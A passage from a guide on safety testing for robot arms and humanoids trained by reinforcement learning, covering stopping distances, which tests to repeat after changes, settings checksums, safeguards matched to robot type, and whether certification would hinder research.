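Lowering the robot's top speed can sometimes resolve a failed stopping test without new hardware. In the earlier example, the tool moved at 1 metre per second, and the tool and the person had to be at least 0.89 metres apart. If the measured reaction time turns out to be 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the required distance grows to 1.15 metres. If the scanner can guarantee only 1 metre of separation, reducing the top speed to 0.84 metres per second brings the required distance back within that limit, before any allowances for the sensor.

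The last scripted test checks the force limit with a command that a new policy might well send. The team can also freeze the control program while the arm is moving to check that the watchdog stops the arm. Finding a fault at this stage takes an afternoon, while the same fault could do much more damage if it occurred when the robot was running unattended overnight.

### What to test again after a change

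| Change | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or plug | Hazard list, weight setting, sensor calibration and trips, stopping distance, scripted moves | Weight, reach and sharp edges may all differ |
| Higher speed | Hazard list, stopping distance, contact force, scripted moves | Braking distance grows with the square of the speed |
| New policy | Check of the safety settings, then a short supervised session | The policy may use postures and speeds that the old one avoided |

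Raising the speed from 1 to 1.5 metres per second lengthens the braking distance from 0.15 to about 0.34 metres, if the arm brakes equally hard. The separation distance rises from 0.89 to about 1.37 metres, so a scanner that was far enough away before may now be too close.

A new policy needs only a short list of tests, but only because the earlier tests assumed the worst command a policy could send. Reinforcement learning may adjust a policy thousands of times in an hour, so nobody could repeat the whole test sequence after each adjustment. If the hazard assessment relied on the policy sending safe commands, every adjustment would invalidate it. The limits also need rechecking if the new policy comes with changes to the underlying controller, such as higher stiffness.

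OSHA describes a quick way to check the settings. The safety controller calculates a checksum, a short number that changes when someone alters a safety parameter. The training program can compare the checksum with the approved value before every session and block the session if they differ. The checksum does not detect worn brakes, so the team should also repeat the stopping test at regular intervals, and more often if training triggers many stops.

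### How much protection each robot needs

The precautions a robot needs depend on how badly it could hurt someone. Training a welding robot with only the precautions suited to a toy arm would endanger people, while giving the toy arm a welding robot's precautions would waste effort. The table gives reasonable starting points for training.

| Robot | Usually enough | What calls for more |
|---|---|---|
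| Light hobby arm | A clamped base, weak motors, covered joints, a blunt gripper and a power switch within reach | A sharp tool, stronger motors or a small child in the room |
| Industrial arm | The full commissioning sequence, with either a screen and door switch or tested limits for contact | Handovers, heavy loads or a gap where a hand could get trapped |
| Walking humanoid | The full sequence, a frame that catches it, a clear area around it and a stop that works from a distance | Walking without the frame or working near people |

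For the hobby arm, the developer can often replace rated circuits with a few measurements. If a kitchen scale shows that the gripper cannot press with more than 10 newtons, and the arm sinks harmlessly onto the table when its power lead is pulled, a second safety channel adds little. The developer should measure the force in every direction and check the gaps near the joints separately.

A humanoid's safety strap needs to hold more than the robot's weight. If an 80-kilogram robot drops 10 centimetres before the strap tightens, and the strap then stretches 5 centimetres like a spring, the peak load is about six times the robot's weight, or 4,700 newtons. The team should test the strap by dropping a dummy weight into it before hanging up the robot. A wireless stop should act when the radio signal is lost, so that a flat battery in the remote control stops the robot instead of disabling the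 button.

### The objection that certification would halt research

A research group may change its gripper on Monday and its control software on Tuesday. If each version needed a certificate, the group would spend more time on documents than on experiments. The *SERL* arm took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a circuit-board component, so even two days of safety tests would take far longer than the training. Some of the paperwork would also be impossible to complete, because there is no established method for giving a learned policy a performance level.

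The objection holds for certifying policies, but is much weaker against testing the safeguards. Two days of commissioning can cover hundreds of training runs if the tool and speed limits stay the same. The group also doesn't need every measure. If a locked screen keeps everyone away from the moving arm, and opening its door reliably stops the motion, nobody has to calculate how hard the arm may press on a hand. The door switch, the emergency stop and the separate reset then become more important, because little else protects people if they fail.

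Physical robots can also need lighter safeguards if they use little force. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety*, a guide for campus researchers, suggests soft grippers instead of rigid metal ones and accepts chains, railings or painted lines as boundaries where the risk is low. Painted lines would be a poor choice for a strong arm because they don't stop someone who walks over them without looking.

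A screen slows manual resets and rules out research on handovers, while a weak arm may be unable to push in a stiff plug. In someone's home, a screen is seldom practical and the developer cannot exclude children or visitors. A robot that explores there has to be weak and slow enough to be safe for the people who might touch it. If the task needs more force than that, the robot should practise it elsewhere.
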